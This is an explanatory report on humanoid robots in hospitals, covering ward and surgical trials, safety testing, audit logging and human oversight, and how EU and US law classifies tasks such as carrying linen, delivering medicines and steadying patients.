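# Accountability, Audit Records and Human Oversight for Humanoid Robots in Hospitals

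## What humanoid robots do in hospitals now

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, and is built to work in spaces made for people. In 2026 a few hospitals were testing or preparing to test humanoid robots for carrying supplies, guiding patients and assisting staff. In most demonstrations so far, a person steered the robot from a distance or stood close by.

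When a robot knocks a patient over or leaves a medicine in the wrong place, the hospital has to establish who or what chose the movement, who had allowed it and which software was running. It can do so only if the robot kept usable records and specific people were assigned to watch it and step in. The records and oversight needed depend on who or what controls the robot, which differs between trials and can change within a shift.

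### The argument over the human shape

Nurses spend about 15% of their working time on logistics, according to *Roboter-Kollege für die Station* (2026), a release on a German project carried by the science news service idw. Hospitals have used transport robots for decades, as Müller notes in *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten*, but the simple ones only drive, so staff have to load and unload them. A robot with arms could open the door, pull out the drawer and put the gloves away itself. *Humanoid robots in the operating room* (Kernbach, Brat and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for touchscreens, drawers and carts, which a human-shaped machine could use without the hospital rebuilding anything. There is also an economic argument, because single-purpose robots often stand idle for part of the day, which idw gives as one reason why so few work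 permanently in clinics.

The objection is that a wheeled or single-purpose machine can do much of this work more safely. A robot that only carries blood samples can fail in fairly few ways, and a tester can check most of them. Kernbach and colleagues concede that task-specific robots may at first be cheaper and less risky, but argue that in the long run one flexible machine might save more labour than several narrow ones. That is a forecast, and they acknowledge that we still lack meaningful studies showing that humanoids are safe or improve surgical outcomes.

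Fraunhofer IPA (2025), a German institute for manufacturing engineering and automation, lists loss of stability and a drained battery among the causes of danger in its guide to humanoid safety. Unlike a four-wheeled cart, which stands still when its motors cut out, a robot on legs may fall on somebody. Some wheeled humanoids may also fall because they balance on two wheels and need power to stay upright.

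Much of the case for a human shape rests on the usefulness of arms, since opening doors and drawers takes hands at the right height. Legs are useful on stairs and rough ground, but hospitals mostly have level corridors and lifts. For fetching and carrying, a stable wheeled base with one or two arms would seem to offer most of the benefit with much less risk of falling.

### Who decided this movement?

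In teleoperation, a person, often in another room or building, directs the robot's movements. Software turns the operator's hand movements into angles for the robot's joints, but it does so imperfectly. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between the operator's movements and the robot's on a Unitree G1, a small Chinese-made humanoid, while it held surgical instruments. The robot's hand followed the operator's about 156 milliseconds late. The instrument tip strayed by only 1.3 mm on straight lines, but by 10.4 mm on a circle 80 mm across (a root-mean-square figure, which gives large errors extra weight), or about a quarter of the radius. The robot can therefore make a wrong movement even when the operator's command is correct, and only a record of both the command and the movement would show whether the error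 came from the operator or the robot.

Under supervised autonomy, the robot chooses its own movements within a task that a person has authorised and can interrupt. For example, a nurse decides that dressings should go to room 12, and the software picks the route, speed and grip. The amount that staff decide varies. In the German project, planning software is meant to schedule the jobs, so the robot might go to the storeroom at three in the morning without an individual order. The trip would then be traceable only to whoever switched the planner on and set its limits.

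A vision-language-action model is an AI model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. It produces a short stretch of movement, then takes in new images and repeats. An engineer can usually find the rule behind a given step in a conventional robot program, but there may be no such rule in this kind of model, because it learned from examples. *Gamer, Handwerker, Ingenieure* (Ilina, 2026) describes one place where such teaching happens, the RoboGym of the Technical University of Munich. About 100 robots train there for industry and logistics, and people teach them by demonstration, by remote control and in simulation. If a nurse gives an instruction to a robot with this kind of software and it reaches for the wrong drawer, none of the people involved chose that drawer. The nurse's instruction started the movement, other people's demonstrations shaped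 it, the company released that version of the model, and the hospital allowed it onto the ward.

These arrangements can overlap. A vision-language-action model can run under supervised autonomy, and a remote operator can take over halfway through a task. A record that gives only the robot's usual mode would therefore be little help to an investigator, who needs to know which mode the robot was in at the second something went wrong.

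### Trials on the wards

The best-documented ward trial is at the Maugeri institute in Milan, in a department for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The robot, Alter-Ego, comes from the Italian Institute of Technology and the University of Pisa. It is about 1.2 metres tall, balances on two wheels and has soft robotic hands. According to the University of Pisa, in teleoperated mode a clinician wearing a headset and holding a joystick sees through the robot's cameras and uses its hands and voice.

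The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, describes 40 experiments with up to 40 patients. It lists remote medical visits and rehabilitation sessions as teleoperated or semi-autonomous. The robot is supposed to work autonomously when it delivers small items such as records and blood collection kits, welcomes new patients, and asks patients to rate their pain. An exploratory function listens for words like "help" and "thirst" and alerts staff.

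In practice, an operator controlled the robot remotely in June, according to The Star's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026), an AFP report from the ward. The report describes a patient entering his pain level on the robot's chest screen, from which the data went straight to the nurses. Autonomous work was due to begin in July, but it is unclear whether it did. On 17 November, La Provincia Pavese's *Un robot in ospedale* still described the work as a pilot, now also at Maugeri's Montescano site, and listed remote, semi-autonomous and autonomous operation without specifying which was in use.

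The trial's design limits what other hospitals can learn from it. The three primary outcomes in the registration are all questionnaires, on usability, satisfaction and workload. According to the summary, the investigators will systematically record adverse events, but the listed outcomes do not include a rate of such events. The investigators also exclude patients with moderate to severe cognitive impairment and patients in isolation for infection. An ordinary ward has both, and confused patients who wander at night are among the patients a robot there would most need to handle well.

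The Charité, Berlin's university hospital, is at an earlier stage. With Fraunhofer IPA and the Berlin company Pi4_robotics, it is adapting the Workerbot9, a service robot already in series production, by adding a gripping arm, more sensors and new software for recognising and handling objects. The robot is meant to check stocks of gloves, compresses and disinfectant in patients' rooms with its cameras, refill them from the ward store and bring urgent items directly to a nurse. Between errands it is meant to read stories aloud or offer crosswords, and Müller also mentions a plan to measure heart and breathing rates without contact. So far the partners have held interviews and made nine observation visits to wards. They showed the robot at a nursing congress in Berlin in November 2026. They intend the robot's own software to control it, but these are all design goals and do not yet show how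 the robot behaves around patients.

### Surgery by remote control

At the University of California San Diego, Liang and colleagues used a Unitree G1 humanoid to remove the gallbladders of two live, anaesthetised pigs by keyhole surgery. They operated in a surgical simulation centre. One senior surgeon controlled the robot throughout both operations from a console with a stereo headset, hand controllers and a foot pedal. Another surgeon stood at the table to hold the camera, pull tissue aside and clean the lens. A second humanoid briefly took over some of these tasks during the first operation.

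Keyhole instruments have to pivot at the point where they enter the body. Purpose-built surgical robots hold that point fixed mechanically. The G1 had to find it with its head camera, using printed markers, and then use software to keep it fixed while the animal breathed and the robot's base slowly drifted. When the drift grew too large, the team stopped and repositioned or recalibrated the robot.

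Before the operations, the researchers used two training exercises to compare the humanoid with hand-held instruments and established surgical robots. In one, eighteen people, six of them surgeons, moved rubber rings between pegs, and in the other, thirteen surgeons did a standard peg-transfer test.

| Average result | By hand | Humanoid | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring transfer, time | 64 s | 75 s | 43 s |
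| Ring transfer, weighted errors | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Peg transfer, time | 878 s | 560 s | 118 s |
| Peg transfer, score out of 100 | 70 | 85 | 98 |

The humanoid's lead over surgeons working by hand is somewhat suspect. The peg test usually has a 300-second limit, and the trained surgeons took nearly three times that on average. They were using unfamiliar wristed instruments after about five minutes of practice, so this isn't really a comparison with ordinary surgery. The gap between the humanoid and the commercial surgical robot is more informative.

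The team completed both pig operations without switching to conventional surgery. Active console time fell from 56 minutes 15 seconds in the first operation to 31 minutes 59 seconds in the second, and robot deployments fell from eight to four. In the second animal, some bile spilled and the liver bed bled, which the team controlled with suction and cautery. The surgeons closed off the duct and artery by hand because no clip applier fitted the robot. Four participants rated overall clinical readiness at 2.5 out of 5 on average and complained of limited reach and strength, recalibration stops and occasional overheating. With two animals and one surgeon, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from practice and how much from an easier second case.

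The timings also show that it is hard to reconstruct events from summary figures. For the first operation, the four listed stages add up exactly to the console time, even though one stage includes clipping done by hand. For the second, they add up to 34 minutes 58 seconds, about three minutes more than the stated total. These inconsistencies hardly matter for a feasibility study, but they would matter to someone investigating who was holding an instrument when bleeding began.

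According to Liang and colleagues, the earlier Surgie study showed that an operator could perform dexterous medical tasks through a general-purpose robot under controlled conditions, though it included no surgery. Kernbach and colleagues describe early tests in which a teleoperated G1 performed tasks ranging from routine physical examinations to emergency interventions and assistance during operations. These studies are decent evidence that a skilled person can do delicate work through such a robot, but they provide no evidence of what the robot would do alone.

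### What the machines can do so far

Autonomous robots are improving quickly from a modest base. Kernbach and colleagues cite reported gains in lower-risk settings such as homes, where success rates rose from 32% to 71% for placing objects and from 57% to 78% for sorting them. They also want robots to be validated in virtual simulations and other settings before any clinical use.

A success rate in simulation measures whether the robot's software can work out what to do. It leaves out most of what a ward manager would worry about, such as how hard a real arm hits, how long the battery lasts, and whether a stranger can get into the controls. Fraunhofer IPA tested these on a physical G1. According to idw, it measured collisions using the force sensors used for industrial robots that work beside people. The results appear in Cleanroom Technology's *Fraunhofer IPA launches benchmark to assess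 humanoid robots for cleanroom and industrial applications*. Collision forces exceeded 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50 kg person and well above the pain thresholds in current safety standards. The battery lasted one hour and 49 minutes in a mix of standing and walking, so a ten-hour night shift would take more than five charges. The testers also found a Bluetooth flaw, since fixed, that could have let an outsider take remote control.

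### A robot on a night ward

In this hypothetical example, a hospital wants to use a humanoid robot on a ward at night, when few staff are present. The robot is 1.6 metres tall, weighs 60 kg, and has two arms and two legs. A nurse gives it a task by voice or touchscreen, a vision-language-action model chooses its movements, and an operator elsewhere in the building can take over by teleoperation.

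The manufacturer is legally responsible for the robot as a product. The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, calls the equivalent role the "provider". The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the robot under its own authority. The manufacturer states the product's intended purpose, which largely determines which laws apply. For instance, the Alter-Ego investigators do not class their robot as a medical device because, they say, it does not diagnose or treat patients. Some products also need a check before sale by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised in the EU to do such checks.

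A runtime monitor, a separate and simpler program inside the robot, checks each planned action against fixed limits and can block it. Staff can override the robot by stopping it, correcting it or taking over from it. After a fault, the robot should reach a safe state, in which it no longer endangers anyone. Throughout the night, it records instructions, decisions, movements, alarms and human interventions in a time-stamped event log. The log is part of the audit trail, the full set of records an outsider can use to reconstruct what the robot did, who authorized it and which software it was running.

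The hospital is considering three tasks. In task A, the robot carries linen from the store to the ward. Dropped sheets do no harm, but the robot may meet a patient walking to the toilet in a dim corridor, and at 60 kg it can knock a frail person down.

In task B the robot delivers medicines to a locked cabinet, and a nurse still hands them out. Even in Milan, the neurologist Rachele Piras told AFP, "no one has considered directly delegating the administration of pills" to the robot. If the box goes into the wrong cabinet or the lock fails to catch, the mistake can go unnoticed for hours, until the morning round.

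In task C, the robot steadies a patient who is getting up, and the patient leans on its arm. The Alter-Ego registration includes nothing like this, and the G1 could not do it because its arms are rated for only 3 kg each. When the robot is handling linen, it can usually deal with a fault by stopping, as long as it keeps its balance. But if its arm suddenly goes limp or locks rigid while a patient is halfway out of a chair, the patient could fall.

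## Working out which laws apply to each task

In both the EU and the US, a hospital robot's legal class depends mainly on the use its manufacturer states for it, and its human shape is irrelevant. The same robot can count as an ordinary machine when it carries sheets and as a medical device when a patient leans on its arm, so the hospital has to classify each task separately.

### From stated purpose to product law

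The hospital should begin with the manufacturer's material. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose under the AI Act comes from the instructions for use, the technical documentation and any promotional or sales material. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) has a similar definition. If the manual mentions only linen but a video on the company's website shows the robot helping a patient out of bed, the video is evidence of a medical purpose.

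The Medical Device Regulation covers any apparatus or software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, including diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease, and alleviating or compensating for an injury or disability. This definition is much wider than "diagnose or treat", the test the Alter-Ego investigators in Milan used to classify their robot as outside device law.

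Carrying linen (task A) and carrying a closed box of medicines to a cabinet (task B) serve none of these purposes, though task B would if the robot's software chose the drug or the dose for a particular patient. A robot that steadies someone who is getting up (task C) is a medical device if the manufacturer offers it for patients who cannot stand safely alone, because it then compensates for an injury or disability.

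For tasks A and B, the main product law is machinery law. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the new regulation deals more directly with software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity. The manufacturer must meet a list of essential health and safety requirements before selling the machine. Some of these also apply to the robot in task C, because a medical device that is also a machine must meet machinery law's more specific safety requirements where the hazard is relevant.

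### The two conditions for high risk

The AI Act adds a further layer of rules, the heaviest of which apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions together:

- The AI is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product.
- That product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, normally a check by a notified body.

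*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes software that serves only convenience, automation or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

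That exception matters a great deal for robots. The Commission's example is a lift in which AI times the doors. The maker may intend the AI only to make the lift efficient, but a badly timed door can injure someone, so the AI is a safety component. Similarly, the vision-language-action model in task A is meant only to get linen to the ward, but a wrong movement could injure a patient, as could a misplaced medicine in task B. The Commission says the danger must be more than theoretical, and it surely is in a corridor full of frail people.

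The guidelines are a draft that the European Commission published in May 2026, before the amendment took effect. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy. Even the final version will not bind courts.

### When a ward robot needs a notified body

Most machines fail the condition about third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation's own Annex I lists products that need such an assessment. A notified body must assess products in Part A of the list, but makers of products in Part B can do the assessment themselves if they follow suitable harmonised standards, which are technical standards that EU law accepts as evidence of compliance. A machine in neither part is outside the AI Act's high-risk class, according to the UK Department for Business,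 Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), written because EU machinery law also applies in Northern Ireland. The department expects relatively few machines to qualify as high-risk for now. This is one government's reading, but it is consistent with the Commission's draft.

Humanoid robots are not on the list as a category, but Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in, where those systems ensure safety functions. A humanoid's classification therefore depends on whether such a system ensures its safety functions.

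Suppose the night-ward robot has a laser scanner and a runtime monitor with fixed rules, which slow it down whenever anything comes within a metre. The vision-language-action model chooses the movements, but conventional parts protect the people nearby. This robot is not on the list, so it is not high-risk. If the manufacturer saves money by replacing the scanner with a neural network that recognises people in the camera images, learned software now performs a safety function. A notified body then has to examine that system, and the robot is high-risk, even though its task of carrying linen has not changed.

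A manufacturer and a regulator could disagree on at least two points, balance and the phrase "self-evolving". Many current humanoids walk with controllers trained by machine learning. The manufacturer can argue that staying upright is simply part of walking, but a fall is dangerous, so software that keeps a stumbling robot upright looks a lot like a protective measure. A manufacturer could also say that "self-evolving" does not describe a network that stopped learning before the sale, while a regulator could answer that the behaviour still came from machine learning. The hospital should ask the manufacturer which reading it has adopted, and for either the notified body's certificate or a written explanation of why there is none.

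Regulation 2026/1744 still lets a manufacturer choose self-assessment where Part B permits it, but under the Commission's draft, that choice does not affect whether a system is classed as high-risk.

### The hospital's own duties for tasks A and B

The AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. For high-risk AI in products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, they apply mostly through each sector's own law. Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when an amendment moved it to Section B.

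Under the new Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 of the AI Act now apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Article 6(1) is the test for whether a system is high-risk. Article 60a lets EU countries permit tests in real-world conditions, and most of the remaining articles amend other laws or deal with transition and review. Article 26, which contains the duties of deployers, does not apply. Those duties include following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs.

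The hospital can therefore work out its position without settling the argument about learned safety functions:

- If the humanoid is not high-risk, Article 26 does not apply, because it covers only high-risk systems.
- If the humanoid is high-risk as machinery, Article 2(2) excludes Article 26.

Either way, a hospital that uses a non-medical humanoid for tasks A and B has no deployer duties under Article 26 unless the Act separately lists the use as high-risk, as it does for emergency triage.

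This gap will remain even after the Commission adds AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which it must do through delegated acts (a form of secondary legislation) that apply by 2 August 2028. Regulation 2026/1744 specifies which parts of the AI Act the delegated acts have to reflect: Articles 8 to 15, on matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These are all requirements for the system or duties of the provider. Article 26 is not among them, and the Machinery Regulation covers companies that make, import and sell machines, with no general set of duties for those who use them. From 2028 a manufacturer of a high-risk humanoid will have to build it so that a person can oversee it, but neither law will require the hospital to have anyone do so.

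### What fills the gap

Until the delegated acts arrive, the manufacturer must still meet the essential requirements of machinery law, such as those on safe control systems and moving parts. EUROGIP stresses that these requirements still apply in full and warns that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes into the delegated acts. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act as evidence that they meet machinery law's AI requirements.

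The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

EU directives on safety at work require the hospital, as an employer, to assess risks, provide suitable equipment and train the staff who use it. These rules protect staff who work near the robot, but patients have to rely on national hospital and patient-safety law, and on liability law after an injury.

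Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy (the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly), also applies to hospitals using AI that is not high-risk. The amendment weakened this article, so a hospital now has to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy but does not have to guarantee any particular level. This is weak protection when staff are working a night shift with a 60 kg robot. A careful hospital could adopt the duties in Article 26 as its own policy and write the manufacturer's share into the purchase contract.

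### Why medical devices stayed in Section A

The AI Act still applies directly to medical devices. The recitals of Regulation 2026/1744, which set out its reasons, justify the move for machinery by citing the sector's "specific nature" and the need to simplify its rules. They give no corresponding reason for keeping medical devices directly under the Act.

Device makers got a narrower concession instead. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit particular AI Act requirements where the product's own law already gives equal or better protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would revise medical device law. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, from RAPS (a professional society for regulatory specialists), describes that proposal as a second attempt to stop double regulation. Lawmakers may have preferred to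 settle the matter in that revision, though this is an inference from the timing.

The concession permits limits on Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not on Article 26, which sets out the hospital's duties for a high-risk medical robot. The Commission can therefore use it to relieve manufacturers of duplicate paperwork, but not to remove those duties.

Whether a medical robot is high-risk depends on its device class. EU law sorts devices by risk from Class I, the lowest, through IIa and IIb to III. The law firm Hogan Lovells reproduces a table from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national regulators, which leads to this result for AI that is a device or a safety component of one:

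| Device | Notified body? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, ordinary | No | No |
| Class I, sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | Yes | Yes |
| Class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |

Devices that a hospital makes for its own use are also outside the high-risk class, according to Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI*.

Task C is hard to place in this table. EU guidance has long treated patient hoists and wheelchairs as Class I. If a robot's arm counts as another such support, it is also Class I, no notified body examines it, and the most dangerous of the three tasks is not classed as high-risk. If the robot is instead treated as an active therapeutic device that exchanges energy with the patient's body, it would be Class IIa or higher. This seems the better fit for a machine that controls its own pulling force, and makers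 of powered exoskeletons for rehabilitation have accepted Class IIa. But the manufacturer proposes the class, and the lower one is cheaper. A hospital offered a Class I robot for steadying patients should ask to see the reasoning for that classification.

### When the hospital changes the task

The manufacturer's stated purpose determines how a robot is classified only as long as the hospital uses it for that purpose. If a ward sister starts using a linen robot to help patients up because it has a strong arm, she has given it a medical purpose that the manufacturer never stated.

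Under the Medical Device Regulation, the hospital may then have to meet the duties of a manufacturer. Devices that a hospital makes and uses itself are exempt only if the hospital has a quality management system and documentation, and shows that no equivalent product on the market would meet the patients' needs. If the hospital met these conditions, its robot would fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, but the same robot would be high-risk if a company sold it as a Class IIa device.

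The AI Act has a comparable rule in Article 25. Anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's role. The original provider must normally supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access for testing. Under the amended text, however, it has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A hospital that makes such a change can therefore take on the provider's duties without getting the original provider's files, so it should check the manual for this exclusion before it signs a contract.

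### Listed uses and the dates

A humanoid can also become high-risk because of a use listed in the AI Act's Annex III, whatever product law applies to its body. One listed use is emergency patient triage. If the robot asked people arriving at the emergency department about their symptoms and ranked them by urgency, its triage software would be high-risk from 2 December 2027. The same applies to software that monitors and evaluates staff performance, which could include the robot's software if managers began to use its records to compare how quickly nurses respond. Article 26 applies to a hospital with one of these listed uses, because the limit in Article 2(2) covers only systems that are high-risk through product law.

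The application dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 in force; machinery in Section B |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for delegated acts limiting duplicate duties in Section A |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III |
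| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products; AI requirements in machinery law |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last date comes from a transitional rule. The high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744, this depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on the market. A private hospital could therefore buy a Class IIa robot in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, if its provider had lawfully sold the first unit before August 2028 and had not significantly changed the design since. If the robot is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by August 2030 regardless, so a public hospital needs to find out whether it counts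 as a public authority.

### Telling patients that they are dealing with an AI

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots as an example of such systems. Patients must receive the information by their first interaction with the robot, in a form that takes account of age and disability, so a small label on the robot's chest would be of little use to a patient without their glasses at night.

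The provider need not tell people what is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A patient can see that a humanoid is a machine, but not whether its voice belongs to software or to an operator elsewhere in the building, so the robot's appearance is not enough. For services that mix the two, the Commission expects providers to disclose the parts that AI generates, unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them. On that approach, the night-ward robot should make clear when software is speaking and when the operator has taken over.

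This duty belongs to the manufacturer. If the robot recognises emotions or sorts people into categories from biometric data, the hospital has a separate duty to inform everyone exposed to the system. The AI Act does not count pain or tiredness as emotions, so this rule covers a robot that looks for fear but not one that looks for signs of pain. The Act also bans emotion recognition on staff at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

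Calling the project a pilot will not usually exempt it. The European Commission points out that the exclusion for testing before a product goes on the market does not cover tests in real-world conditions. However, a separate exclusion covers systems that exist solely for scientific research.

The machinery amendment complicates the disclosure duty because Article 50 is not among the few provisions that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Read literally, the AI Act would from August 2028 not require disclosure for a humanoid with learned safety functions, but would require it for a less risky one. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this, and a regulator could argue that the robot's conversational software is a separate AI system that is not high-risk, so Article 50 still applies to it. Until this is settled, the hospital can require disclosure in the contract.

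### Does working near patients make a humanoid high-risk?

Kernbach and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that classification under the AI Act depends on intended use rather than form. They said that humanoids doing non-clinical environmental services would generally fall outside the high-risk categories, but that those working near patients or on safety-critical tasks, such as handling sterile instruments, would be high-risk and need formal risk management, documentation and human oversight. Their paper appeared five days after lawmakers signed the amendment and two weeks before it took effect.

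They are right about use and form. The rest does not hold as a general rule, because distance from a patient is not one of the conditions in Article 6(1). The linen robot in task A passes within an arm's length of patients all night but is not high-risk if conventional parts handle its safety functions. A cleaning robot that never goes near a bed could be high-risk if it relies on a neural network to avoid people. Even a robot that steadies patients is not high-risk if it is an ordinary Class I device. A robot that hands over sterile instruments would be high-risk if it were a Class IIa device, but the reason would be its device class.

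The amendment also undermines the second half of their claim, because the AI Act no longer imposes the risk management, documentation and oversight they describe on a humanoid that is high-risk as machinery. Machinery law will impose the manufacturer's share of these duties in 2028, but neither law will impose the hospital's share. A surgeon who relied on this passage to plan a trial would expect legal protection that isn't there.

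### The dispute over the amendment

Industry objected to paying for two assessments of the same safety system. For example, a system that stops a machine before it hits someone would have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, welcomed the end of double assessment and put the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure is an upper limit from an interested party, based on a report by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. DIGITALEUROPE also complained that medical technology companies, 95% of them small or innovative growing firms by its count, still face two sets of rules.

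Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, goes further. She considers the changes more cosmetic than real, and thinks the EU has only gained time while leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

The argument against the amendment is that lawmakers postponed the rules for listed uses by 16 months and those for AI in products by a year while companies kept putting robots into wards. Manufacturers cannot easily prove compliance without the missing standards, so it is fair to give them more time. But the lack of standards is a much weaker reason to postpone duties that a hospital could carry out now, such as having a competent person watch the robot.

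The argument against double regulation is persuasive where two laws require the same thing, since a manufacturer should not have to prove twice that its robot stops in time. But machinery law has no equivalent of Article 26, so removing that article for machinery eliminated no duplicate checks and left hospitals without a duty they would otherwise have had for high-risk machines from August 2027. A better amendment would have moved the manufacturer's requirements into machinery law and kept Article 26 for those who use the machine.

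### The same tasks in the United States

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so a hospital there has to start with the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules on medical devices. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device, roughly, as an instrument or machine intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Moving linen or a closed box of medicines serves none of these purposes. Congress has also excluded software for a hospital's administrative support from the definition, but that exclusion does not cover the robot itself, which can physically injure people.

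The FDA judges a product's intended use from objective evidence, including its labels, advertising and design, and spoken statements by company representatives. If the manufacturer of a linen robot starts promoting it for steadying patients, it is marketing a medical device and must meet the FDA's requirements for one. Powered patient lifts and walkers have their own FDA categories, some of which are exempt from review before sale. A humanoid that chooses its own movements might not qualify for an exemption, because exemptions generally do not cover devices with a different fundamental technology. The manufacturer would probably have to show that the robot is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, or use the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk.

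If the hospital alone gives the robot the clinical task, the legal position is less clear. Federal law leaves doctors largely free to use a lawfully marketed device for other purposes, but a linen robot was never marketed as a device. In 2000 the FDA announced that it would hold hospitals that reprocess single-use devices to the same requirements as manufacturers. A hospital that reprogrammed its linen robot for task C would also risk being treated as a manufacturer.

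For robots that are not medical devices, the main federal law is the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, has relied on this general duty and on guidance to address robots. Healthcare Facilities Today's *OSHA Spotlights Safety Risks from Use of Robots* (2022) reports that OSHA and its partners expanded the robot chapter of its technical manual, which inspectors use when they visit sites with robots. As in Europe, this law protects employees, so it covers a nurse injured by a robot but not a patient.

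The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals set up governance, inform patients where appropriate, protect data, monitor quality, assess risk and bias, train staff and report safety events. The guidance covers both clinical and operational tools, so a hospital could sensibly apply it to all three tasks. It was voluntary when it came out, and a hospital could not lose its accreditation for ignoring it.

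Some states have added disclosure rules. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care or treatment, which would cover task C but probably not task A. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to include a notice when they use generative AI to communicate clinical information to a patient, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. This would apply to a robot explaining test results, but not to one asking someone to step aside. Since January 2026, California has also prohibited AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence, so a manufacturer that calls its humanoid a nurse may be breaking the law. These state laws may change, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, though an executive order cannot repeal them.

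For the night-ward robot, the classification comes out as follows.

| | Task A: linen | Task B: medicines to a cabinet | Task C: steadying a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product law | Machinery | Machinery | Medical device, plus relevant machinery requirements |
| High-risk under the AI Act? | Only if learned software performs a safety function | Same as task A | Yes in Class IIa or above; no in ordinary Class I |
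| Hospital's duties under Article 26 | None | None | From 2 August 2028 if high-risk, subject to the transitional rule |
| Who must disclose the AI (EU) | Manufacturer, if the robot interacts with people | Manufacturer, if the robot interacts with people | Manufacturer |
| US class | Not a device | Not a device while it only transports | Device |
| Main US rules | Workplace safety law | Workplace safety and pharmacy law | FDA device law, workplace safety law and state disclosure laws |
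| What would change the class | A patient uses the robot for support | The software selects a patient's drug or dose | The manufacturer withdraws the medical purpose |

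## Checking what the robot's safety standards cover

Sellers mostly support their claim that a robot is safe with a list of technical standards. These are documents in which experts agree on how to build, test or describe a type of product. The main publishers are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and, for electrical equipment, the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission).

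Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Conforming to a standard, even a harmonised one, is evidence of compliance only with the legal requirements that standard covers. A robot can conform to a standard that has no rules on disinfection and still carry an infection from one room to the next.

### How to read a certificate

ISO does not certify products. A robot described as "ISO-certified" may have a certificate from a testing company or only the manufacturer's own declaration, and the hospital should find out which. It should also check that any certificate covers the whole robot, because a certified battery or laser scanner is very little evidence that the rest of the robot is safe.

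Even a good certificate proves only that one design met a set of written requirements when somebody examined it. Suppose the seller of the night-ward robot offers a certificate for ISO 13482:2014, the 2014 edition of the standard. That edition covers "personal care robots", according to DIN's *Robotics*, a catalogue entry from the German standards body. A revision, which ISO circulated as *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts. A robot can be certified to the 2014 edition without anyone checking it against these clauses, so it might have a flaw like the one Fraunhofer IPA found in the G1's Bluetooth.

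The next thing to read is the scope, which lists what the standard covers and excludes. In the 2024 draft, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a robot can conform without meeting any of the recommendations.

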